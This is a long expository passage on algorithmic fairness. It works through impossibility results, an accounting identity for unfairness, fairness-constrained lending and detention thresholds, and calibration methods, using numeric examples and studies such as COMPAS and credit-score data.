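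A general proof that two groups can differ and still satisfy every criterion on a list works by counting conditions. Each criterion requires the average of some quantity to be equal in both groups, so a list of *m* criteria imposes *m* conditions. The requirement that each group's shares add up to 100% imposes one more. If people's data can take at least *m* + 2 different values, then people in one of two identical groups can always be moved between those values without changing any average on the list. The groups then differ but still satisfy every listed criterion. They would fail some other criteria, including one designed to detect that difference.

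Unlike the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which shows that certain criteria cannot hold together, this result shows that criteria which do hold together prove less than they seem to. It also does not require different base rates. Matsui Smola and Smola call their theorem the source of the older ones, but this overstates the connection, because the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues needs only a few averages.

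The result depends on a very broad notion of unfairness. Any difference between the groups in the distribution of their recorded features counts, whether or not it affects anyone's treatment. If Black defendants in a county are younger on average than white defendants, a criterion that compares average ages is violated before a tool has scored anyone. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a given difference matters depends on the application, and they leave out definitions of fairness based on causes or on the treatment of similar individuals.

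They also conclude that unfairness comes from the data, not the algorithm. That follows from their definition, but it poorly describes the bank that scored applicants by zip code alone, because the unfairness there came from the bank's choice to ignore everything else about them.

A finite list of comparisons can be enough for an audit with a limited purpose. COMPAS has ten possible scores, so comparing two groups at each of the nine thresholds above the lowest score can establish whether they have the same distribution of scores. An auditor needs infinitely many comparisons only if the data can take infinitely many values and the auditor wants to rule out every possible difference.

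A few well-chosen comparisons can also capture most of the difference between two groups. In the COMPAS data, Matsui Smola and Smola found that two comparisons accounted for about 90% of the gap between the records of Black and white defendants, measured as a squared distance. They needed 12 for men and women in the Adult income data and 30 for white and non-white Californians in census data. They chose the comparisons by finding the directions in which people's records varied most, so the figures do not show how much of the gap an audit of precision, error rates and calibration would detect.

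## How much unfairness must remain

When base rates differ, an imperfect score has to break at least one of the theorem's three conditions, but the version with tolerances is too loose to show by how much. A newer equation gives the exact amount. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider any score that is calibrated over the whole population, whether or not it is calibrated within each group. They prove that

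miscalibration between groups + score gap among people without the event + score gap among people with it = squared error × difference in group share

where each term on the left has a weight. In the two-score example, with 1,000 people in each group, the left-hand side is:

| Term | Gap (A minus B) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 at both scores | – | 0 |
| Score gap, people without the event | 37.1% − 24.4% = 12.7 points | 0.64 × 0.438 × 0.563 = 0.158 | 0.020 |
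| Score gap, people with the event | 52.7% − 37.1% = 15.6 points | 0.36 × 0.611 × 0.389 = 0.086 | 0.013 |
| **Total** | | | **0.033** |

Miscalibration is the difference between the two groups in how often the event occurs among people with the same score. A score gap is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Each difference is weighted by the share of all people who have that score or outcome, multiplied by the fraction of them in group A and by the fraction in group B, so it counts most where there are many people and the groups are evenly mixed.

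On the right-hand side, the mean squared error over all 2,000 people is 0.192. Group A makes up 61.1% of the people who have the event and 43.8% of those who do not, a difference of 0.174. Multiplying the mean squared error by this difference gives 0.033 again, which Elzayn and Goldin call the "total unfairness budget".

### Where the total comes from

The proof divides the difference between the groups' base rates into parts. Every figure below includes a factor of 1/4, the product of the two groups' shares of the population.

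1. The base rates differ by 16 points, which gives 0.16/4 = 0.04.
2. The average scores also differ by 16 points, or 0.04. If the score is calibrated overall, the first figure minus this one is the miscalibration term, which is zero here.
3. Part of the difference in scores arises because more people in group A have the event, and people who have it score higher. Across both groups they average 46.7%, against 30% for everyone else. That distance is one-sixth of the way from 0 to 100%, and it accounts for one-sixth of the 0.04, or 0.007.
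4. The other 0.033 is the score gap among people with the same outcome.

That one-sixth also measures the tool's accuracy. Giving everyone the overall base rate of 36% as a score would produce a mean squared error of 0.230, and the two-score tool reduces this by one-sixth, to 0.192. A perfect tool would have no error, and the difference in outcomes would then explain the whole difference in scores.

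### Shrinking the total and moving it

The same 2,000 people could face other tools:

| Tool | Squared error | Total | From miscalibration | From score gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scores 36% | 0.230 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 |
| The two-score tool | 0.192 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.033 |
| Same two scores, equal error rates | 0.192 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0 |
| Calibrated scores of 10% and 90% | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.016 |
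| Perfect prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both groups, the tool in the third row gives a score of 60% to two-thirds of the people who have the event and a quarter of those who do not. It is as accurate as the original, so the total stays the same, but people who score 60% now have a risk of 68% in group A and 51% in group B. A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only redistribute the total in this way. Discarding information, as in the first row, makes the total larger.

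The third row also shows that adding these terms together is odd, because the total combines complaints from opposite groups. Group A can complain when its harmless members score higher than group B's, while group B can complain when a score of 60% overstates its members' risk.

Elzayn and Goldin extend the identity to flags by treating each label as a score. In ProPublica's original counts for Black and white defendants, 62% of flagged people and 32% of the others had a new arrest. The identity's total for these labels is 0.026. About 56% of it comes from differences in error rates, which ProPublica criticized, and about 44% from differences in predictive values, the measure Northpointe used in its defense. The total would have been 0.029 if every defendant had received the same score, so the labels reduced it by only 9%.

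Elzayn and Goldin trained four kinds of model on the Broward County data to predict reoffending within two years, without using race, and gave them more and more facts about each defendant. As the squared error fell, the total fell too, as the equation requires, apart from small errors in estimation. In a second, more informative experiment, they applied standard methods for making predictions fairer and found that those which reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. The methods also tended to reduce accuracy, so the total grew. Penalizing the score gap among reoffenders reversed the gap among non-reoffenders.

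### What the total leaves out

The terms can be positive or negative, so they can cancel each other out. The total can therefore be small even when there are large gaps in opposite directions, and one term can exceed the total if another is negative. PATTERN's general tool overstated Black men's risk relative to white men's, which would make the miscalibration term negative. The score gaps between Black and white men who behaved alike would then have to be larger than in a calibrated tool of the same accuracy.

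The weights also don't measure how much a gap matters morally. If group A made up 1% of the population instead of half, the total would be about 24 times smaller, even though its members' scores would not change. Elzayn and Goldin say that the identity describes a constraint and does not determine which allocation is right. The identity also covers only two groups at a time.

*The Pokémon Theorem* contains a related equation that is easier to interpret, because its weights add up to one. For a calibrated score, a weighted average of the two score gaps equals

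difference in base rates × (1 − *d*)

where *d* is how much higher people with the event score, on average, than people without it in the same group. In group A, *d* is 0.156, so the average gap must be 16 × 0.844 = 13.5 points, and at least one of the two gaps must be that large. In Broward County, where the base rates differ by 12 points, a calibrated score could keep both gaps within 5 points only if reoffenders scored at least 59 points higher than non-reoffenders on average. If COMPAS's two labels are read as risks of 62% and 32%, the distance is between 8 and 9 points.

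The constraint is weaker when outcomes are not simply yes or no. Suppose borrowers fail to repay anywhere from 0% to 100% of a loan, with every share equally likely. A lender knows only whether the loss will exceed half, so it predicts a loss of 25% or 75%. One group makes up 10% of the borrowers with smaller losses and 90% of those with larger ones, and its members are spread evenly within each half. Borrowers with the same prediction have the same average loss in both groups, and borrowers with the same loss always get the same prediction, even though the groups' average losses differ and the predictions are imperfect. With outcomes like these, a more accurate tool can have more total unfairness. Elzayn and Goldin show that meeting both measures is again impossible if the group's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome and the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome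 does. The lender's prediction breaks the second condition because it jumps from 25% to 75% when the loss passes 50%.

### How close is close enough?

A court or bank may not need exact equality between groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) searched for combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in two groups and differ only slightly between them. They searched in steps of one percentage point and found 3,640 combinations when these rates had to be equal and 199,314 when they could differ by up to 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both base rates were near 50%.

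They call each combination a "feasible model", but it is only a set of rates that the arithmetic allows. In Broward County, the identity would allow a false positive rate of 28%, a false negative rate of 53% and a precision of 64% for Black defendants, each about 5 points above the figure for white defendants. But in the sample that Flores and colleagues analysed, a court could have reached the same false positive rate for Black defendants with a false negative rate of 45%, by choosing at random between thresholds of 5 and 8, so meeting the tolerance would mean deliberately missing more reoffenders than necessary.

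Bell and colleagues also tested five real datasets, none about crime. The datasets covered school exams in Ukraine, students in Portugal, bank customers in Taiwan, diabetes patients in Bangladesh and census respondents in the United States. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race, the researchers looked for a set of people to flag that kept each of the three rates in one group between 0.8 and 1.2 times the rate in the other. The set also had to be as precise as one chosen without that constraint, with precision capped at 70%. They found such a set for at least one list length in 29 of the 32 cases. For loan default in Taiwan, every list length worked for men and women, whose base rates were 24% and 21%, but none worked for education levels, where base rates ranged from 11% to 25%.

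The program chose these sets using data on who went on to default or fail. The experiment therefore shows that suitable sets exist, but not that a lender could pick them out in advance. Bell and colleagues leave finding such models to later work.

Bell and colleagues' tolerances also allow some large differences. They chose ratios because a 5-point tolerance would accept false positive rates of 0.2% and 4%, although the second is 20 times the first. But ratios can hide large differences when rates are close to 100%, as false negative rates are when a tool flags few people. Suppose two groups have base rates of 20% and 40%, and a tool has a precision of 70% and a false positive rate of 2.5% in both. By the identity, its false negative rates are 77% and 91%, which pass the test even though its recall is 23% in the first group and 9% in the second. This leniency probably helps explain why they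 found short lists easier to make fair.

Whether a tolerated gap is small depends on what happens to the people flagged. Among the 1,795 Black defendants in Broward County who were not arrested again, a gap of 5 percentage points is about 90 people. That might be acceptable if a flag meant an extra reminder about a court date, but it is hard to call negligible if a flag meant jail. Bell and colleagues sensibly recommend consulting the people concerned and setting the tolerance before looking for a model.

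Later papers have mostly cited the result with approval. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites it as evidence that impossibility results often overstate the practical trade-offs, though it gives the number of datasets as 18 instead of five. Elzayn and Goldin explain that Bell and colleagues found more solutions for better predictors because greater accuracy leaves less unfairness to distribute.

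A study of prisons in Catalonia comes closer to a practical test because it checked its models against outcomes that were not used to build them. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used records of 17,542 releases to predict who would return to prison on a new sentence within five years. They built simple points systems, then searched among those that were almost equally accurate for the ones with the most similar error rates across age, sex and nationality. For people released in 2019, the largest gap in error rates fell to about 5 percentage points, with little loss of accuracy. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) likewise argues that reducing false positives need not increase false negatives.

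That is a gain for anyone whose tool is worse than it needs to be. But Singh and Castillo did not try to equalise precision. Their preferred method gives each person the lowest score from any of 78 similar models, and has a false positive rate of 28% and a false negative rate of 31%. If both age groups had those error rates and the base rates in the full data (36% for people aged 30 or over and 50% for younger people), precision would be 58% for the older group and 71% for the younger one. The small gaps in error rates may also be partly due to chance. The same method had a gap of 14 points in false positive rates on the training data, but less than 1 point on the 2019 releases.

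### How far accuracy can rise

Better prediction is the only remedy that shrinks the total, but predictions would have to improve a lot. To halve the total for COMPAS's labels, a calibrated tool would need to assign a probability of about 87% to the outcome it predicts for every defendant. COMPAS's predictions are right about 65% of the time.

People predict recidivism no better than risk tools do. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that in Dressel and Farid's original 2018 experiment, 400 online participants each judged 50 short descriptions of defendants and were right 62% of the time. According to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, several commentators have used this result to argue that such tools are no more accurate than laypeople. The result also suggests that recidivism is hard to predict from the facts usually on file.

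More complex models have not predicted much better. The systematic review *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* found an average AUC of 0.74 across studies of recidivism. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, performed about as well as more complex methods. The average accuracy was 81%, but that figure is hard to interpret without the base rates. In Catalonia, Singh and Castillo compared their points systems with CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and found a balanced accuracy of about 70% for both.

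The same pattern appears outside crime. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used survey data on American children from birth to age 9 to predict 484 outcomes for the children and their families at age 15, including whether the child had been suspended from school. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and even for the most predictable ones, this elaborate procedure typically did little better than a very simple one.

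None of this proves that accuracy has a fixed limit. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), discussing an earlier contest on the same survey, points out that weak predictions can result from real randomness, unrecorded facts or too few people for so many variables. Cantrell and colleagues had only 2,121 families and more than 15,000 variables, and they used methods that were already standard when they began. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, notes that work in other fields has found that more data can improve both accuracy and fairness. But the Catalan researchers had thousands of cases and only 43 facts about each person, and the more complex model still did almost no better. For recidivism, new kinds of information would probably help more than another algorithm applied to the same records.

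## Loan decisions: one cut-off or one for each group

Lenders can put a price on each kind of error more easily than courts can. Suppose a lender earns 100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 400 on one that ends in default. If an applicant's risk of default is *r*, the lender's expected profit is

100 × (1 − *r*) − 400 × *r* = 100 − 500 × *r*

which is positive when *r* is below 20%. More generally, if a repaid loan earns *g* and a default loses *l*, the cut-off is *g*/(*g* + *l*). The applicant's group doesn't appear in this formula, because a 15% risk costs the lender the same whoever presents it. A lender with calibrated scores therefore earns most by using one cut-off for everybody.

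### What a single cut-off does to good payers

Suppose the scores take two values, 10% and 30%, and are calibrated in both groups. A loan to someone with a 10% risk earns 50 on average, and a loan to someone with a 30% risk loses 50, so the lender approves only the lower-risk applicants. For 1,000 applicants from each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 10% (approved) | 700 | 400 |
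| Risk of 30% (refused) | 300 | 600 |
| Would repay | 630 + 210 = 840 | 360 + 420 = 780 |
| Would default | 70 + 90 = 160 | 40 + 180 = 220 |
| Good payers refused (false positive rate) | 210/840 = 25% | 420/780 = 54% |
| Defaulters approved (false negative rate) | 70/160 = 44% | 40/220 = 18% |
| Profit | 35,000 | 20,000 |

Precision is 30% in both groups, but a reliable applicant from group B is more than twice as likely to be turned down as one from group A.

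To bring group B's false positive rate down to 25%, the lender can refuse only 195 of the group's 780 good payers. It already lends to 360 of the other 585, so it must approve another 225, all of them among the 600 higher-risk applicants. Only 70% of the higher-risk applicants repay, so the lender has to approve about 321 of them to reach 225 good payers, and the other 96 or so default. The extra loans lose 50 each on average, which cuts the profit on group B from 20,000 to about 3,900.

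The lender could instead equalise the rates by turning away about 269 of group A's lower-risk applicants at random, so that it refused 54% of good payers in both groups. This would cost about 13,500, compared with 16,100 for lending more to group B. A lender interested only in profit would choose it, even though it helps no applicant. Lending more to group B would be cheaper if group A had more than about 1.2 times as many applicants as group B.

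The table compares these options with one that equalises both error rates:

| Rule | Approved, A and B | Good payers refused, A and B | Defaulters approved, A and B | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 20% | 700 and 400 | 25% and 54% | 44% and 18% | 55,000 |
| Equal false positive rates, lending more to B | 700 and 721 | 25% and 25% | 44% and 62% | 38,900 |
| Equal false positive rates, lending less to A | 431 and 400 | 54% and 54% | 27% and 18% | 41,500 |
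| Both error rates equal | 518 and 504 | 45% and 45% | 32% and 32% | 40,700 |

### Separate thresholds and equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues worked out how to find the most profitable rule of this kind for any score. Their method changes how the lender uses the score, not the score itself. The lender needs past data on scores, groups and repayment to set the rule, but only an applicant's score and group to apply it.

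The method starts by drawing a separate ROC curve for each group. Each threshold corresponds to a point on the group's curve, so the lender can equalize both error rates only at a point the curves share. If the curves don't cross, they share only the useless endpoints, where the lender approves everybody or nobody. If they do cross, the crossing may still be a poor compromise between the two kinds of error.

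The lender can get around this by randomising. It sets two thresholds for a group, approves everyone on the safe side of both, refuses everyone on the risky side of both, and holds a lottery for the people in between. This lets it reach points below the group's curve, where its decisions are less accurate than the score allows, but not points above it. The lender therefore has to match the group whose repayment it predicts worst, and gives up some accuracy for the others.

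"Equal opportunity" is a one-sided version of the same requirement. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but there is no condition for people who would default. This means equal true positive rates with Hardt and colleagues' reversed labels, or equal false positive rates when a refusal counts as the positive. A lender can usually achieve equal opportunity with one fixed threshold per group. The worked example needs a lottery only because 600 people in group B have the same score.

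Hardt and colleagues tested the rules on 301,536 credit scores of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people, recorded by the credit bureau TransUnion in 2003. They assumed that the lender breaks even at a default rate of 18%.

| Rule | Profit, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, each at the group's 18% default rate | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
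| Both error rates equal | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

The most profitable rule used a separate threshold for each group, because the same score corresponded to different default rates in different groups. A single threshold for everyone cost the lender only 0.7% of the maximum profit, but it made qualifying much harder for Black people who would not default than for others who would not default. Requiring equal approval rates reversed this disparity and cost about 30% of the maximum profit, while equal opportunity removed it and cost about 7%.

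Equalising both error rates cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity, because the scores predicted default best for white people and the lender could not use that extra accuracy. The lender also lent more cautiously overall, which made loans slightly harder to get for good payers in every group.

These percentages are better for ranking the rules than for forecasting a bank's losses. The 18% was the rate of default on any account a person holds, while the rate for a new loan was about 2%. Hardt and colleagues used the broader measure because it makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalised error rates clearer.

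"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" defends equal opportunity partly by its effect on incentives. A lender that uses a single threshold has little reason to spend money on predicting repayment better in a small group, so people in that group who would repay are refused loans because the lender cannot identify them. Under equal opportunity, the lender bears the cost of poor predictions and can reduce it by collecting better data. The argument is good when the lender responds by lending more to the badly predicted group, but weaker when it is cheaper to refuse more people from the other group, as in the worked example with groups of equal size.

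Hardt and colleagues also use two invented situations to prove a limit on what their criterion can detect. In one, the most accurate score relies partly on race, or on a stand-in such as the languages an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it relies only on wealth, which differs by race and directly affects whether people repay. Many people would object to the score only in the first situation. Yet scores, groups and outcomes follow exactly the same statistical pattern in both, so no test that uses only those three can tell the situations apart.

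### When an extra loan harms the borrower

So far, approval has counted as a benefit to the applicant. But of the 321 extra borrowers in group B, 96 default, and a default damages their credit. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this by assuming that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. The expected change for a borrower with a risk of *r* is

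75 × (1 − *r*) − 150 × *r* = 75 − 225 × *r*

which is positive when the risk is below 33%. The lender in the worked example stops lending at 20%. Loans to people with a risk between 20% and 33% therefore cost the lender money but help the borrowers on average. The extra borrowers in group B have a risk of 30%, so they gain an average of 7.5 points. That average combines 225 people who gain 75 points with 96 who lose 150. If the risk were 40%, the average borrower would lose 15 points and the lender would lose money too.

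Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximising lender never lowers a group's average score if its cut-off is stricter than the borrowers' break-even point. A fairness rule can lower the average by requiring many loans to borrowers below that point, which Liu and colleagues call "active harm". They use "relative harm" to mean that a group's average score improves less than it would have if the lender had maximised profit.

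They tested the rules on the scores of Black and white people in the data Hardt and colleagues had used. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, as in the worked example, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black people. Equal opportunity changed it by about as much as profit maximisation did. When a default cost ten times as much, the lender was more cautious with everyone, and none of the rules caused active harm.

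A lender that must approve the same share of two groups loses the least profit by keeping the larger group's approval rate close to its most profitable level and moving the smaller group's rate to match. If the larger group also repays more reliably, the lender may approve many people in the smaller group who are likely to default.

Liu and colleagues, however, found cases in which equal opportunity harms the disadvantaged group and equal approval rates help it. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to that group. If the group divides sharply into safe and risky borrowers, the lender may approve a smaller share of its members than of the other group's, but a larger share of its good payers. Equalising the share of good payers approved would then mean refusing more of the disadvantaged group.

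Errors in the score also change the result. If a lender systematically underestimates how likely a group is to repay, it already lends that group too little, so a rule that increases lending is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which the lender chooses the loans that most raise the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting how much profit it gives up.

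That would require a good model of what loans do to borrowers, and the paper's model is deliberately simple. Its gains of 75 points and losses of 150 are assumptions. It treats a refusal as harmless, although someone who can't borrow to repair a car may lose a job. It also covers only one round of lending. The main objection holds despite these simplifications, because a rule can equalise approvals or error rates and still leave the people it was meant to protect worse off.

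### Thin files and noisy scores

Groups can have unequal error rates even if their base rates are equal, because lenders know more about some applicants than others. A hypothetical third group has the same mix of risks as group A, with 700 applicants at 10% and 300 at 30%. Many of them have thin credit files, meaning few accounts or a short history, so the lender puts a quarter of the applicants at each risk level in the wrong category.

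| | Full files (group A) | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Lower score | 10% (700 people) | 12.5% (600 people) |
| Higher score | 30% (300 people) | 21.25% (400 people) |
| Base rate | 16% | 16% |
| Good payers refused | 25% | 37.5% |
| Defaulters approved | 44% | 47% |
| Profit | 35,000 | 22,500 |

The scores are still calibrated and the cut-off is still 20%, but the lender makes more errors of both kinds. It refuses 175 of the safer applicants, who look too much like the riskier ones, and lends to 75 of the riskier ones.

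Noise pulls scores towards the group's average, so more noise doesn't always mean more refusals. A lender that knew nothing about individuals would give everyone their group's average score, approving everybody in this group (average risk 16%) and nobody in group B (22%). Noise is therefore worst for good payers in groups whose average risk is above the cut-off.

*Predictably Unequal?*, a study of machine learning in the American mortgage market, points out that a more accurate method spreads predicted risks further apart around the same average. Some applicants move below the cut-off, and others, including some who would have repaid, move above it.

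Thin files, or credit records with little history, are a problem in American lending. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. For applicants who didn't get a mortgage, they looked at missed payments on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards. The score's AUC was about 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and about 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes than for everyone else.

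Blattner and Nelson tested whether the gap arises because a model fits the majority best. They built their own models from the records of about 365,000 applicants. They trained a separate model for each group, and they also reweighted the data so that each group counted equally. Neither change narrowed the gap much, even with advanced machine learning.

More of the gap in AUC came from differences in applicants' credit records. The number of accounts, the length and type of borrowing, and past defaults together accounted for roughly half of it. The AUC was 0.72 among applicants with only one or two accounts on file, compared with 0.85 among those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious default on file, which makes later defaults harder to predict.

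The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suspected that lenders outside the main credit bureaus, such as payday lenders, held the missing information, but adding payday loan records did not help. Another possible explanation is less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict.

Blattner and Nelson then simulated a mortgage market in which credit scores were equally precise for everyone. The gap in approval rates between minority and other applicants shrank by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people who had been mistakenly refused. The size of the effect depends on their model's assumptions, including normally distributed risks and noise, but the direction is plausible. Separate thresholds could equalise the false positive rates without any new data, but the lender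 still couldn't tell which applicants with thin files would repay. Refusals also perpetuate the problem, because people who can't borrow can't build the record that would show they are reliable.

### Recent evidence from American lending

Newer data show the conflict between calibration and error rates nationwide. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit bureau records to census data and found large racial gaps in credit scores by age 25, which they attribute mainly to differences in missed payments. The 2025 version reports that two tests of bias in the scores had opposite results.

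On calibration, the scores favour Black borrowers, who fall behind on payments more often than white borrowers with the same score. But among people who always pay on time, Black consumers have lower scores than white consumers. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* reports an average gap of more than 30 points among 25-year-olds with spotless records before and after the score was taken. Hispanic consumers' scores were 13 points lower than white consumers', and Asian consumers' were 10 points higher. Calibrating the scores by race would lower Black borrowers' scores relative to white borrowers', and so widen the gap between Black and white borrowers who always pay.

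Noise may explain part of the miscalibration. In a riskier group, more of the people with a good score have it by luck, so they default more often than people with the same score in a safer group. Blattner and Nelson found this pattern when they simulated scores with no built-in bias. Noise would also fit the finding that the miscalibration is largest in early adulthood and shrinks as people build up their credit files. But the gaps barely change after age 30, so thin files are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

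Many lenders charge riskier borrowers more instead of refusing them. The lender in the worked example would break even on loans with a 30% risk of default if each repaid loan earned about 171 instead of 100. It could then approve everybody, but 54% of the good payers in group B would pay the higher price, compared with 25% in group A.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined prices at an American online lending platform where software makes every decision. They used 79,251 personal loans from 2019 and estimated borrowers' race and gender from names and addresses. If the platform had priced risk correctly, loans to each group should have been about equally profitable, or slightly more profitable for riskier groups, because the platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans. Instead, loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to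 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%.

The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same information. Their model underestimated Black borrowers' risk and slightly overestimated women's. At the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men, so the platform's own score probably had the same errors. A single cut-off on such a score is in effect more lenient towards Black applicants and stricter towards women.

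Adding race and gender to the model corrected the calibration but barely improved how well it ranked borrowers, raising the AUC from 0.665 to 0.667. Approvals would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women, and Black borrowers' interest rates would rise by an average of 0.8 points. American fair-lending law forbids lenders from using such a model. Coots and colleagues did not calculate error rates, but the corrected model would refuse some Black applicants who would have repaid, so the correction would probably raise the false positive rate for Black applicants.

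Language models could introduce a simpler kind of unfairness. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2025) gave such models real loan applications, varying the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, especially when the credit score was low or the loan was risky. Different base rates can't justify that gap, because the compared applications differed only in race.

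## Changing the decision rule to meet a chosen measure

A court can set a separate threshold for each group, as a lender can, but the result is more crimes and needless detentions rather than lost profit. Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out how a court could meet several fairness measures with the least harm of this kind, and estimated how much harm each measure would cause in Broward County.

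### What equal rates cost a court

Suppose a court has room to detain 800 of the 2,000 people in the two-score example. It prevents the most offences by detaining the 800 people who score 60%. To equalise the false positive rates without changing the number of detentions, it has to release 174 high scorers from group A and detain 174 low scorers from group B in their place.

| | One threshold | Equal false positive rates |
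|---|---|---|
| Detained, A and B | 600 and 200 | 426 and 374 |
| False positive rate, A and B | 43% and 11% | 30% and 30% |
| Offences prevented | 480 | 410 |
| Harmless people detained | 320 | 390 |

Each swap frees someone with a 60% risk and detains someone with a 20% risk, so the court prevents 70 fewer offences in total. Because the number of places is fixed, detaining 70 fewer future offenders means detaining 70 more harmless people. The swaps free about 70 harmless people in group A and detain 139 in group B.

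Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that a single risk threshold for everyone prevents the most crime for a given number of detentions. If the court must also equalise false positive rates or selection rates, its best rule is one threshold per group. Within a group, the court does better to detain higher-risk people before lower-risk ones. Suppose it releases one person with a 20% risk of offending and instead detains two people who each have a 60% risk. On average, this frees 0.8 people who would not have offended and detains 0.8 others who would not have. The false positive rate stays the same, but the court prevents 1.2 offences instead of 0.2. The basic version of the proof assumes that all violent crimes are equally harmful and that all detentions are equally harmful, though detaining a child's only carer plainly does more harm.

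The estimates are based on 3,377 Broward County defendants and a risk model built for the study. Every rule detained 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS scored as medium or high risk. "Low-risk" here means anyone the single threshold would have released.

| What the rule equalises between Black and white defendants | Low-risk share of detainees | Extra violent crime by released defendants |
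|---|---|---|
| Share detained | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 7% |
| Share detained among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

If the court applied the second rule to all 3,377 defendants, about 140 of its roughly 1,010 detainees would be low-risk. The third rule would detain fewer low-risk defendants because it allows detention rates to differ when the difference reflects earlier convictions, which the researchers sorted into four bands. If a court accepted every recorded fact as a legitimate reason for different rates, the third rule would not constrain its decisions.

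These effects depend on keeping detentions at 30%. A court could instead equalise false positive rates by releasing more Black defendants and detaining nobody in their place. It would then jail no low-risk people to satisfy the measure, but violent crime would rise by more. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also suggest keeping one threshold and making its errors rarer or less harmful. A county could collect better data, raise the threshold for everyone, or supervise risky defendants in the community. The false positive rates would probably still differ, but the county would jail fewer harmless people.

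### Giving some people a vaguer score

An agency may want to keep its scores calibrated and balance only one kind of error. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, show that this is sometimes possible, but only by making the predictions for one group worse. They measure errors by average scores, as in the impossibility theorem.

Take a more accurate tool, with calibrated scores of 10% and 90% and the same base rates of 44% and 28%. Harmless people average 16.1% in group A and 12.5% in group B. To raise group B's average to 16.1%, the tool picks some of its members at random and gives them the group's base rate as a score. The share it must pick is

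(16.1 − 12.5) / (28 − 12.5) = 23%

The scores remain calibrated, because 28% of a random sample of group B will have the event. But about 180 people whose score was 10% now have a score of 28%, as do about 50 people whose score was 90%, and nobody in group A has gained anything. The gap in average scores among people who have the event has widened from 12 points to 21. By the accounting identity, the loss of accuracy leaves more total unfairness to distribute.

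Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method can do better than this if the predictions for group A are already as good as they can be. They still object to their own solution because it harms one group without helping the other and lets chance decide who is harmed. A court with a detention threshold of 25% would have to tell a defendant that his record, which contained no errors, put his risk at 10%, but that it was detaining him because a random draw had replaced his score, leaving him no fact to dispute.

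Often the method isn't available. The least informative thing a calibrated tool can do is give everyone in a group that group's base rate, and this limits how far the group's average can move. Pleiss and colleagues found that the change COMPAS needed was beyond that limit. In ProPublica's counts, if each label is treated as a score equal to the actual rate of new arrest among people in that group who received it, Black defendants who were not arrested again have an average score of 47.5%. Giving every white defendant the white base rate would raise the average for white defendants who were not arrested again to only 39.4%.

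The researchers also tested the method on income and heart disease data. In the income data, equalising the average scores of men and women with high earnings widened the gap in average scores between men and women with lower earnings. Only the heart disease data needed little change, because the combined cost of errors was already similar for middle-aged and older people. The researchers conclude that an agency may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both. Balancing two error costs while keeping calibration would again require perfect prediction.

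### Calibrated scores that lead to equal error rates

A calibrated score can lead to equal error rates if a court uses a different threshold for each group. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show when a developer can achieve the same result with one threshold for everyone by changing the scores instead.

Suppose a court flags everyone with a risk of at least 40%. Starting from the original two-score tool, the developer pools 205 of group A's 600 high scorers, drawn at random, with the group's 400 low scorers. In group B, the developer likewise pools 154 of the 800 low scorers with the 200 high scorers. Each person's new score is the actual rate for their pool.

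| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 395 people, all scoring 60% | 354 people, all scoring 43% |
| Below the cut-off | 605 people, all scoring 34% | 646 people, all scoring 20% |
| False positive rate | 158/560 = 28% | 203/720 = 28% |
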